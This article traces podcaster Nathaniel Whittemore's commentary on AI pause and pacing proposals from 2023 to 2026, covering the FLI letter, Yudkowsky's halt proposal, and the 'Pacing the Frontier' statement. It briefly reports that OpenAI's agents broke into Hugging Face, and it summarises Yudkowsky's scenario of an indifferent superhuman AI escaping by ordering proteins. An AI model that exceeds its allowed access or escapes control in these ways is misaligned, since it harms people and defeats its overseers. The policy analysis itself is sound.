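# Nathaniel Whittemore on the 2023 AI pause letter and later calls to halt or slow AI

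## The 2023 pause letter, Yudkowsky's op-ed and Whittemore's first coverage

Nathaniel Whittemore, known to his listeners as NLW, hosts *The AI Daily Brief*, a daily podcast of news and commentary on artificial intelligence. Since 2023, researchers, executives and campaigners have repeatedly asked AI companies and governments to stop or slow work on the most capable AI systems, and Whittemore has discussed these appeals on his show. Two texts from March 2023 framed the debate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer who had been warning about AI for some twenty years, argued in an op-ed for a worldwide stop with no end date.

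Whittemore came to the subject from finance and cryptocurrency. His show *The Breakdown* offered daily analysis of macroeconomics, bitcoin, geopolitics and "big picture power shifts". According to his CoinDesk author biography, he also advised crypto companies on strategy and communications, had worked as a venture capitalist at Learn Capital, and was on the founding team of the petition website Change.org. (*The Breakdown* still runs, but a 2026 episode from its present publisher, Blockworks, has a different presenter.) The feed of his AI show, *The AI Daily Brief*, begins with a trailer of 4 April 2023, "Introducing The AI Breakdown", and two full episodes of 12 April. His episode notes used the name *The AI Breakdown* until at least late May 2024 and the present name by August 2024. He describes the show as covering topics from image generators to ["alignment and x-risk"](#), meaning how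 to make AI systems do what people want, and whether AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it.

### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, but the press began covering it a week later. Perrigo (2023) reported it early on 29 March in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. The institute asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the long and expensive computation that turns data into a working model. GPT-4, released on 14 March, was the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The institute said it wanted a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", not a pause on AI development in general. Two days after the first news reports, it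 repeated in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that the request did not apply to other research or to products already on the market.

The signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. They objected that "unelected tech leaders" were making these choices for everyone else. They said a lab should develop a powerful system only once it had good reason to think the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and that larger possible effects required stronger reasons. OpenAI had written that at some point the most advanced projects might need to agree to limit how fast the computing power behind new models grows, and the signatories answered, "That point is now."

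The letter gives little detail on verification. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors, but it named no inspector and no method. The independent outside experts it proposed would audit the safety protocols that labs and researchers were to write during the six months, not the pause itself. Verifying the pause would have required other tools, such as a way to track large pools of computing power, which the institute listed among the things developers and policymakers should create. The threshold was also hard to measure. The institute wrote "more powerful" than GPT-4 in the letter and "larger" than GPT-4 in the FAQ, and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size secret, so nobody outside the company could have told from public information whether a rival's new model crossed the line.

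If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium". The institute did not say which governments, under what law or with what penalties. It offered precedents for society stopping a dangerous technology: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which biologists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous. None of these had several of the world's richest companies racing to sell it, so they are weak evidence of how a pause on AI would have fared. The rest of the programme, meant to outlast the six months, included regulators dedicated to AI, liability for harm that AI causes, marks to tell synthetic media from real, and public money for safety research.

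Kahn (2023) put the number of signatories at more than 1,100 on 29 March; by 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatures. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak drew most of the headlines. The AI researchers who signed included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Prize, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed. But the institute's list of prominent names contains only three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and nobody who gave OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. It includes none of the leaders of the frontier labs, the companies that were building the most capable models and would have had to stop. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk said in June he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted his opinion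 on the record.

### Yudkowsky's case for a halt

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Its executive director, Nate Soares, signed the letter, but Yudkowsky did not, and he explained why in TIME on 29 March. He respected the people who had signed and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but he thought they had understated the danger and asked for too little to deal with it.

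The signatories had written about "human-competitive" AI, but Yudkowsky was concerned with AI smarter than people. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical points lie, and that a lab might pass one without noticing. If that happened with anything like present methods, he expected everyone on Earth to die. In his view, the AI would not need to hate people. Engineers do not know how to make it care about them, and without that care it would have other uses for the atoms they are made of. It would win because it would be far faster and cleverer than its opponents. He thought keeping it inside computers would not help for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email them.

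Yudkowsky thought six months was too short, partly because of the amount of work. He wrote that more than sixty years separated the first idea of AI from the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. On that estimate, the letter's six-month minimum was about a sixtieth of the time required. Engineers normally learn from their failures, he argued, but here the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He also saw no plan that the six months would serve. OpenAI intended to have future AI systems do the safety research, and DeepMind, by his account, had no plan at all. He would have backed a plan for survival that needed only a six-month moratorium, if there had been one.

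The thirty-year figure is a guess by analogy, and Yudkowsky gave no derivation. His conclusion does not depend on the exact number, because if the work takes even five years, a pause that ends on schedule leaves most of it undone. A critic would do better to challenge one of two earlier claims, that present methods would produce a system indifferent to people or that such a system would be strong enough to kill them all. Yudkowsky mostly asserted these claims rather than arguing for them. His comparison with a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player, illustrates a hopeless mismatch but does not show that the first system to outthink people would have so large an advantage.

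His remedy was a moratorium on large new training runs, "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He toyed with one carve-out, for AI that would work only on biology, would never see text from the internet and would stop short of talking or planning, and he said he would drop even that if it complicated matters. The practical measures aimed at hardware:

- Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips on which labs train their models, and track every GPU sold.
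- They would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms got more out of each chip.
- They would sign agreements at once to keep the forbidden work from moving to another country.

Yudkowsky wanted these measures backed by force. If a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wanted its members to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of one.

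Those passages caused an uproar, and he added two clarifications within two days. In the first, on 30 March, he replied to people who had accused him of calling for violence. He wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, that lawful force differs from unlawful force, and that he had openly stated what his proposal would require so that opponents could argue that it was too much. In the second, he denied having proposed nuclear first strikes. He meant that the allies should destroy a dangerous data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and should announce this well in advance so that nobody miscalculated.

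He also conceded to his critics that most treaties bind only the states that sign them. His precedent for acting against a non-signatory was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Osirak supports only the easier half of the proposal, striking states that cannot retaliate with them. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt any of it. He thought a coalition prepared to strike non-signatories would be extraordinary but possible, unlike a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily.

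### Pause, halt and pacing

The institute asked for a pause, a temporary stop to training above a stated level. Yudkowsky asked for a halt, a stop with no end date. The two differ in more than length, because they differ in what happens if nobody does anything further. When a pause runs out, training resumes unless someone acts to prevent it. Under a halt, training stays off until somebody makes the case for starting again. The letter sits a little awkwardly between the two. Its authors wrote "at least" six months, and wanted protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but did not say whether labs could resume if the protocols were not ready by the autumn. (Whittemore looked back at the letter in September 2023, when the six months were running out.)

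Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves, without necessarily stopping it. OpenAI's remark about the growth of computing power described pacing, but the signatories used it to support a pause, which is a stronger measure. A lab can agree to let its training runs grow more slowly and still begin a new one every month. Yudkowsky's cap on computing power would also amount to pacing if governments kept it fixed, because better algorithms would keep getting more ability out of the same hardware and AI would go on improving at a slower rate. He wanted the cap to fall for that reason.

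The word "pacing" became prominent with the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. In *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, Whittemore said the signatories wanted the US government to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown in case AI progress began to move faster than society could control.

In July 2023 Whittemore devoted an episode to a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company was purposely limiting its Bard chatbot to give society time to catch up. This differs from a pause in development, because a company can hold back a finished product while its unreleased models improve as quickly as ever.

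*Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for an immediate pause. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten from later in the 2023 debate, contrasted this simple version with a "Surgical Pause", timed for just before dangerous AI arrives. Safety researchers learn more when they have advanced models to experiment on, so if the world can pause for only six months, it should wait until then. The weakness is that someone has to recognise that moment, and Yudkowsky had already warned that a lab might not. The same post described a "Regulatory Pause", which ties the stop to a plan for what politicians will do with the time. The institute had supplied a long list of aims for such a plan, but no timetable.

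### Whittemore in March and April 2023

*The AI Breakdown* did not yet have a podcast feed when the letter and the op-ed appeared. On 29 March, CoinDesk's *The Breakdown* covered an alleged campaign to cut crypto companies off from banks, and the next day it covered the RESTRICT Act, a bill widely understood as a way to ban TikTok. None of its episode titles from 26 March to 12 April mentions the letter, the op-ed or AI, though Whittemore could have discussed them without naming them in a title. No recording or transcript of his coverage from these weeks is available, so his arguments for and against a pause at the time are unknown, as is whether he treated the letter and the op-ed differently.

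The titles and notes do show which subjects he chose once the new show was running. One of its two opening episodes, on 12 April, was "Should the US Gov't Have to Review and License AI Tools?" Licensing resembles the certification system the institute had asked for. Unlike a pause, which stops every developer above a certain threshold for a set time, it lets each developer proceed once a reviewer is satisfied, and it can last indefinitely without stopping the field. How much it slows developers depends on what the reviewer demands and whether they need the licence before training a model or only before selling it.

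The other opening episode covered AutoGPT, a free program that used GPT-4 to break a goal into smaller tasks and work through them with little human help. The pause proposed in the letter would not have prevented this kind of advance, because AutoGPT added new abilities to an existing model.

*The Breakdown* covered the subject a day later. *An AI Primer for Bitcoiners* (Whittemore, 2023) explained generative AI and large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and argued that bitcoin enthusiasts had a "particularly important vantage point" on the AI debate. On 17 April Whittemore surveyed the strategies of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Adobe and Apple under the heading "The AI Arms Race". Licensing came up again in May, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. In his episode of 20 May Whittemore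 asked whether that testimony was "just regulatory capture", in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors.

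## Whether companies and governments could arrange a slowdown

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the 2023 letter. In July 2026 one of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, joined more than 1,100 lab employees in signing "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Whittemore discussed it on 29 July, the day after it came out. He took seriously the signatories' reasons for not slowing down alone, but thought they were naive about the government they were asking for help.

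### What the signatories asked for

Besides Amodei, Whittemore named Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta; John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

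In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted a tally from the evening of 28 July that listed 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its lab DeepMind. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that was nearly one in ten employees at Anthropic, about one in thirty at OpenAI and one in fifty at Google DeepMind. Signatories tended to be senior. Mowshowitz thought the only conspicuous absence was Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI.

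The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than anyone can understand or control. Society may then need "the option to buy time", they argued, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down first, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole field at once. So they asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

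That request would not have immediately changed what any lab did. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause". Some wanted more than the text asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow down, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, signed but opposed any stop. To get all of them to sign, the statement had to leave open when pacing would begin, how slow would be slow enough and who would decide.

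The 2026 call is vaguer than the 2023 letter, which named a threshold and a length of time, but it is more practical about verification. The Future of Life Institute demanded a verifiable pause in 2023 and left the means of verifying it for later, whereas the 2026 signatories asked for those means first.

### Why one lab would not slow alone

The signatories blamed "competitive pressure" for the labs' failure to slow down on their own. Whittemore took this to mean a prisoner's dilemma, but he feared the public would hear it as an excuse for making money. The table illustrates the dilemma for two labs with invented scores. Higher scores are better, and lab A's score comes first.

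| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A scores 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A scores 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both race and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had paced.

Now suppose an inspector fines any lab that races 2 points. Racing against a pacing rival now brings 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 for pacing. Racing against a racing rival brings 2 − 2 = 0, less than the 1 for pacing. Both labs therefore do better by pacing. But if the inspector catches a racing lab only with probability *q*, the expected fine is 2*q*. Without the fine, racing beats pacing by one point whatever the rival does, so the fine deters racing only if *q* is above one half. Rules therefore achieve little unless inspectors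 can reliably see who is training what.

Fudan University summarised a report that reached the same conclusion about real labs. A lab that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer, so the report proposed a joint suspension across several countries, provided it could be effectively verified.

The dilemma depends on the order of the scores, which people in the labs might dispute. A lab whose leaders think a race could end in catastrophe should not give winning it a score of 4. If racing against a pacing rival is worth only 2.5, a lab does best to pace when its rival paces, and still to race when its rival races. The labs' problem is then mistrust, and talks and public commitments can achieve much of what would otherwise require a fine. Gao's warning suggests that he sees the danger this way, though his employer might not.

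A lab can also have good reason to pause alone when the danger comes from its own models. Altman said OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, while it worked out how to contain them. In mid-August Whittemore discussed a voluntary training pause at OpenAI and asked whether there was room in the debate for "concrete standards instead of blanket bans". Such a pause gives a company time to fix its safeguards, but every other lab can keep training.

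### From the labs to Washington and Beijing

If labs in several countries have to slow down together, someone must get those countries to negotiate. Whittemore allowed that government may be the only body able to do this, and that the risks of involving it may be worth taking.

He thought China was the signatories' real reason for going to Washington. In his reading, they knew that no pacing effort could work without China, and that relations with Beijing were the one part of the problem the labs could not handle themselves. He thought they should have said so plainly, which would have made the statement much stronger. The table supports the claim that pacing depends on China. Two American labs that agree to pace get their 3 points each only if nobody outside the agreement is racing. If a Chinese lab is racing, they are in the same position as the lab that paced while its rival pulled ahead.

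Whittemore thought it would be hard to get China's government to act against its own interests for a global cause. On the Monday of that week, its commerce ministry had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" over threatened sanctions for distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

Whittemore was harsher about Washington. He wrote in his newsletter that American AI policy was the work of a chief of staff, two cabinet secretaries, a man who had spent "about five minutes" in government and was loud on Twitter, and "whatever mood strikes the president on a given day". To him, lab employees seemed to expect the White House of the television drama *The West Wing*, where a conscientious president debates technical details while assembling a coalition. He also wrote that power handed to the government "does not come back".

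Recent events gave him some grounds. Nolan described two months in which the Trump administration had restricted frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A lawyer whom Whittemore quoted expected an international regime to work the same way or worse, with companies receiving orders that made no sense to them and having no recourse except to lobby and hope.

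Whittemore's reasoning implies that only the government could coordinate a slowdown and that it is unfit to do so. These views are consistent, but they leave him without a route to an agreement with China. He asked only that people be honest about the risks.

### The critics and defenders he quoted

Whittemore spent much of the episode on other people's reactions. His newsletter said the main criticisms all had merit, but he did not endorse them all himself. For example, he defended the signatories against Samira Khan of Google DeepMind, who accused them of signalling moral superiority. He believed nearly all of them had used the means available to make themselves heard.

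The investor Steven Sinofsky mocked the signatories for asking the government to stop work they were free to leave, and wrote that they should quit and use their scarce skills elsewhere if they disliked what their companies were doing. Whether they quit is a fair test of their sincerity, but quitting is a poor way to slow AI, because the company can hire a replacement and its rivals carry on. Sinofsky's criticism applies more strongly to the senior signatories, who can change what a lab does and were the main target of Whittemore's own complaint.

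Suhail, the founder of the software company Mixpanel, wanted regulators to deal with the lab whose model hacks people and leave the rest of the industry alone. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst and long-standing opponent of AI regulation, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down whenever they liked, but that it was outrageous for the two leading labs to seek limits on the whole sector, and that this made fears of regulatory capture more credible. His more important objection was that a global pacing body would bind America and not China. The economist Christian Catalini of MIT asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Xiaoyin Qu, an AI entrepreneur, predicted that development of the Chinese model Kimi K4 would not slow down, and preferred to give everyone cheaper access to AI.

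Catalini's question is a strong objection to American labs slowing down by themselves. It is weaker against what the signatories wrote, because they asked for an international effort and gave the disadvantage of slowing alone as their reason. Thierer similarly treated a request to develop tools as a surrender to a global authority that nobody had yet designed. His worry about regulatory capture is harder to answer, because a rule that slows every lab equally keeps today's leaders in the lead. Amodei replied to accusations of this kind in August. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, and that the effect of regulation depends on its details. He is right that the details matter, but the statement he had signed three weeks earlier did not include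 any.

On the other side, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing down might be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan to do so. Whittemore compared this to a boat trip, where a sensible person prepares if the forecast gives a 50% chance of a storm. McCoy called the statement the first of its kind that he found "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government for something the labs could not do on their own. Whittemore thought this explanation came closest to the real logic and based his reading about China on it.

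The collection by thezvi also contains a partial reply to the worry about China. The mechanism could begin with just the United States and China, and countries that follow their lead could join later. That would make the negotiation smaller, but it does not explain why Beijing would want to take part. The Chinese government would have a reason to join if it feared losing control of AI, but not if it saw pacing as an American device for staying ahead.

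### Whether governments give power back

Whittemore's claim that power given to government "does not come back" is too strong as a general rule, and AI policy provides a counterexample. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. The government held this power for less than fifteen months before Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

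Anthropic's suspension of models in 2026 is a second, more mixed case. Anthropic restored access after several weeks, but the export-control powers behind the restriction remained, and officials could use them again. By June 2026 Trump, who had thrown out Biden's order, had issued his own, which set a deadline for a framework on AI safety testing. This record better fits a narrower version of Whittemore's claim, that individual restrictions come and go with presidents but the government's ability to impose them tends to survive.

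An executive order is also the easiest rule to undo, because the next president can cancel it with a signature. Repealing a law takes a majority in Congress. A treaty with its own inspectors would create an institution with staff and give other countries an interest in keeping it. States do leave treaties, though, as the United States did in 2019 when it withdrew from its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles. Whittemore's fear is most plausible for the kind of permanent international body that serious pacing might need.

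But his two complaints about Washington point to opposite dangers, and for anyone trying to arrange a slowdown, the bigger one may be that government gives up power too easily. If policy follows the president's mood, a pacing agreement might not last once that mood changes. China would have to ask whether an American promise would survive the next election, just as American labs ask whether China would keep its word.

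### What he wanted from the labs' leaders, and what followed

Whittemore wanted the heads of the leading AI labs to act before they petitioned. He asked why Altman and Amodei had not put aside their differences and jointly published "their first thoughts, not their final thoughts" on when pacing would be necessary. He said they could also have set a date for the next round of talks and recruited the heads of the few other labs that control the frontier. Without such steps, he said, the petition "just reads as not serious".

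The proposal is modest and requires neither an act of Congress nor a treaty. It could help a good deal if the labs' main problem is mistrust, but if it is the temptation to race, a date and a list of criteria will not restrain a lab that expects to win by defecting. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust when he signed, and Altman said he was looking for an approach that would not feel like "collusion among frontier labs". But publishing criteria is very different from agreeing to limit output, so competition law explains the absence of a private deal better than the absence of a joint statement.

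Some of what he asked for soon began to happen. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed that the labs regulate themselves through a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The body would have a mostly independent board and could withdraw a model's certification. Amodei endorsed the idea on 15 August, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), so two leading labs now backed the same plan. But by 28 August, the headlines in Whittemore's episode notes included one saying that "a proposed self-regulatory body for AI", apparently the same plan, had stalled.

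In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, state legislators who were lead authors on three frontier AI safety laws called on all the labs to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Like Whittemore, they wanted the companies to act first, though they were much more alarmed than he was.

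Amodei called for a slowdown later that month. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). That was close to the recruiting Whittemore had wanted, and it brought in the head of the one company that Mowshowitz had missed among the July signatories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out the legislation he wanted:

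- Labs would have to assess the risks of their models and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies.
- The government could block risky training.
- A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period comes closest to the "first thoughts" Whittemore had asked for, since it specifies what triggers a delay and how long the delay lasts. It is pacing in the strict sense rather than a general pause, which Amodei opposed. But Amodei wrote the plan alone and relied on Congress to enforce it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", a charge Suhail and Thierer had made in July.

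Contacts with China also went further than the tone in July had suggested. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reported that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. None of this committed either country to slow down, but it showed that China was willing to talk despite an earlier hostile ministry statement.

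Congress had three major proposals before it by 4 December, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) found that each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which controls products more directly than the pace of research. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what the July signatories had in mind, because it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time for people who think AI may soon automate its own development.

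A law of this kind would meet part of Whittemore's objection to Washington by giving the decisions to a named regulator under written rules, instead of leaving them to a few officials arguing on social media. But the Commerce Department answers to the president, and a law is harder to reverse than an executive order.

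## Whether open letters work and how the public hears them

By July 2026, after three years of covering such appeals, Whittemore was tired of open letters. His criticism of "Pacing the Frontier" expanded into an argument against open letters as a tactic, and he predicted that the public would hear the signatories' main argument as an excuse.

### The pause letter after six months

The pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in March 2023 would have ended on 22 September. The next day Whittemore released an episode called "6 Months After the '6-Month Pause' Letter". No transcript is available, so it is not known which reflections he presented or what he thought of them. His rejection of open letters in 2026 does not show what he thought in 2023.

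The same week, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), in which eight signatories gave rather different accounts of the months since the letter. Yoshua Bengio saw a "groundswell of alarm" and governments willing to talk. The psychologist Gary Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities", no new laws and no technical fix for models that make things up. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, wrote that he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and to see how people responded.

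Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, described a similar aim. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. His "key goal" was to legitimise a worry that many people hid for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". He thought the letter had achieved this, telling The Guardian (2023) that it had made alarm about AI "socially acceptable" and pointing to US Senate hearings and the British government's plan for a summit on AI safety.

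Six months after the letter, the labs had not slowed down. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its newsletter, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, that the race between them had if anything intensified. In an interview that AIPressRoom reprinted as *Six months on from the “pause” letter*, Tegmark said the companies were "still going full steam ahead" and that America still had no meaningful regulation.

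Tegmark's account of the aim deserves some caution because he gave it after the letter's demand had failed. The signatories had asked labs to stop immediately, without presenting this as a way to start a conversation. But Musk had already admitted in June that he expected no one to agree, and Tallinn's explanation matches Tegmark's, so it is probably not just an excuse made up afterwards.

It is harder to establish how much the letter achieved. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the date on the letter, and senators might well have held hearings without any petition. Public worry also did not keep rising. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. If the letter raised public alarm, part of the effect had worn off within two years. Tegmark's claim is more believable when applied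 to researchers and politicians, who had reputations to protect and would notice who had signed.

### Whittemore's case against open letters

In the July 2026 episode, Whittemore said the open letter should go on the "junk heap of history". He argued that a letter's political power comes entirely from showing off who signed it. But people have learned from social media to look for gaps between how others present themselves and how they behave, so a display of names makes them ask what the signatories are doing. "Saying we should take action is not the same as taking action," he said. These signatories could do a great deal, since they included co-founders, chief scientists and a chief executive.

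Whittemore objected that open letters make even sincere people look insincere. He did not accuse the signatories, who numbered 1,224 by the time he recorded, of posturing.

Musk would have been a good example, though Whittemore did not use him. Musk signed the 2023 letter and then founded his own AI company. Tegmark explained that Musk wanted a pause but felt he had to "stay in the game" without one. That may be true, but someone who wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up would say the same thing.

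Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the start-up Inflection AI, was harsher about the 2023 letter than Whittemore was about its successor. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), he accused its authors of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need. More than 1,100 people from inside the labs signed the 2026 letter, which counts against his claim, but its drafters had dropped the word "pause". On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz called the letter "masterfully worded" and thought it mattered that the drafters had distinguished pacing from a pause or shutdown, and preparing for a slowdown from starting one. Hoffman may have been right that the old demand put developers off.

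Tegmark's aim is a partial answer to Whittemore's case. If a letter is supposed to make a worry respectable, it has to show off its signatories. A nervous researcher can learn from an anonymous survey that many colleagues agree with her, but a list of names also shows her that respected people will admit it in public. This works best the first time, and by 2026 Altman and Amodei had been talking about the dangers of AI on television for years, so the subject no longer needed a letter to make it respectable. The new information in July was how many lab employees wanted a way to slow down, which Mowshowitz took as strong evidence that support was greater than people had thought.

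Whittemore's demand that signatories act is fair to the few who run labs, but most of the 1,224 signatories could not have slowed their employer down. The demand hardly applies to the 2023 letter, because the heads of the frontier labs did not sign it. Letters about AI tend to come either from outsiders, who cannot do what they are asking for, or from insiders, who have to explain why they don't just do it.

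Whittemore's own alternative, a joint statement by Altman and Amodei, would also have been a public document that relied on famous names for its influence. But the two men would have committed themselves to something, which is a good argument for letters of that kind. It isn't much of a reason to give up on letters altogether, and later in the same episode he said that the existence of this letter made the worst outcomes less likely.

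### The Statement on Superintelligence and its poll

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 between the two letters, called for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would end only with "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. This halt would not apply to weaker AI. The organisers said they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed the rush, meaning that people would know this and know that others knew it too. Tegmark had wanted something similar in 2023, but this time the institute announced the aim in advance.

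The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had organised its own statement on extinction risk in 2023, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign a letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. The Center counted more than 50,000 signatures. Dean Ball objected that the letter did not explain how anyone would carry out such a ban. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. Ball later signed "Pacing the Frontier", which called for the kind of mechanisms he had found missing.

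Whittemore does not appear to have devoted an episode to the statement. That week The AI Daily Brief covered ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser.

With the statement, the institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults, which Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The main result in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) was that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) put the "never" group at 30%, which leaves about 34% who would allow it once it was proven safe. On a separate question, 64% also supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

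Tegmark overstated these results when he said, according to Fortune (2025), that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted companies to build it as quickly as possible. That count includes as opponents both undecided people and those who were happy for development to proceed through normal business processes. Supporters of normal or rapid development together made up 16% of the sample.

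Support for a pause is weaker than it looks, because respondents rated each policy separately and many approved of several. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support. The next most popular options were regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software, even though new drugs go through years of trials before sale and most software goes through none. Most people would apparently accept a pause, but the poll does not show that they would choose it over strict regulation. Respondents had also read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which could have alarmed some of them, though the same text mentioned "enormous benefits".

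Other pollsters have asked the simpler question of whether AI is developing too fast. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reported answers from 2023. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported answers from 2026, as did *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which described an AP-NORC poll.

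| Source and date of poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

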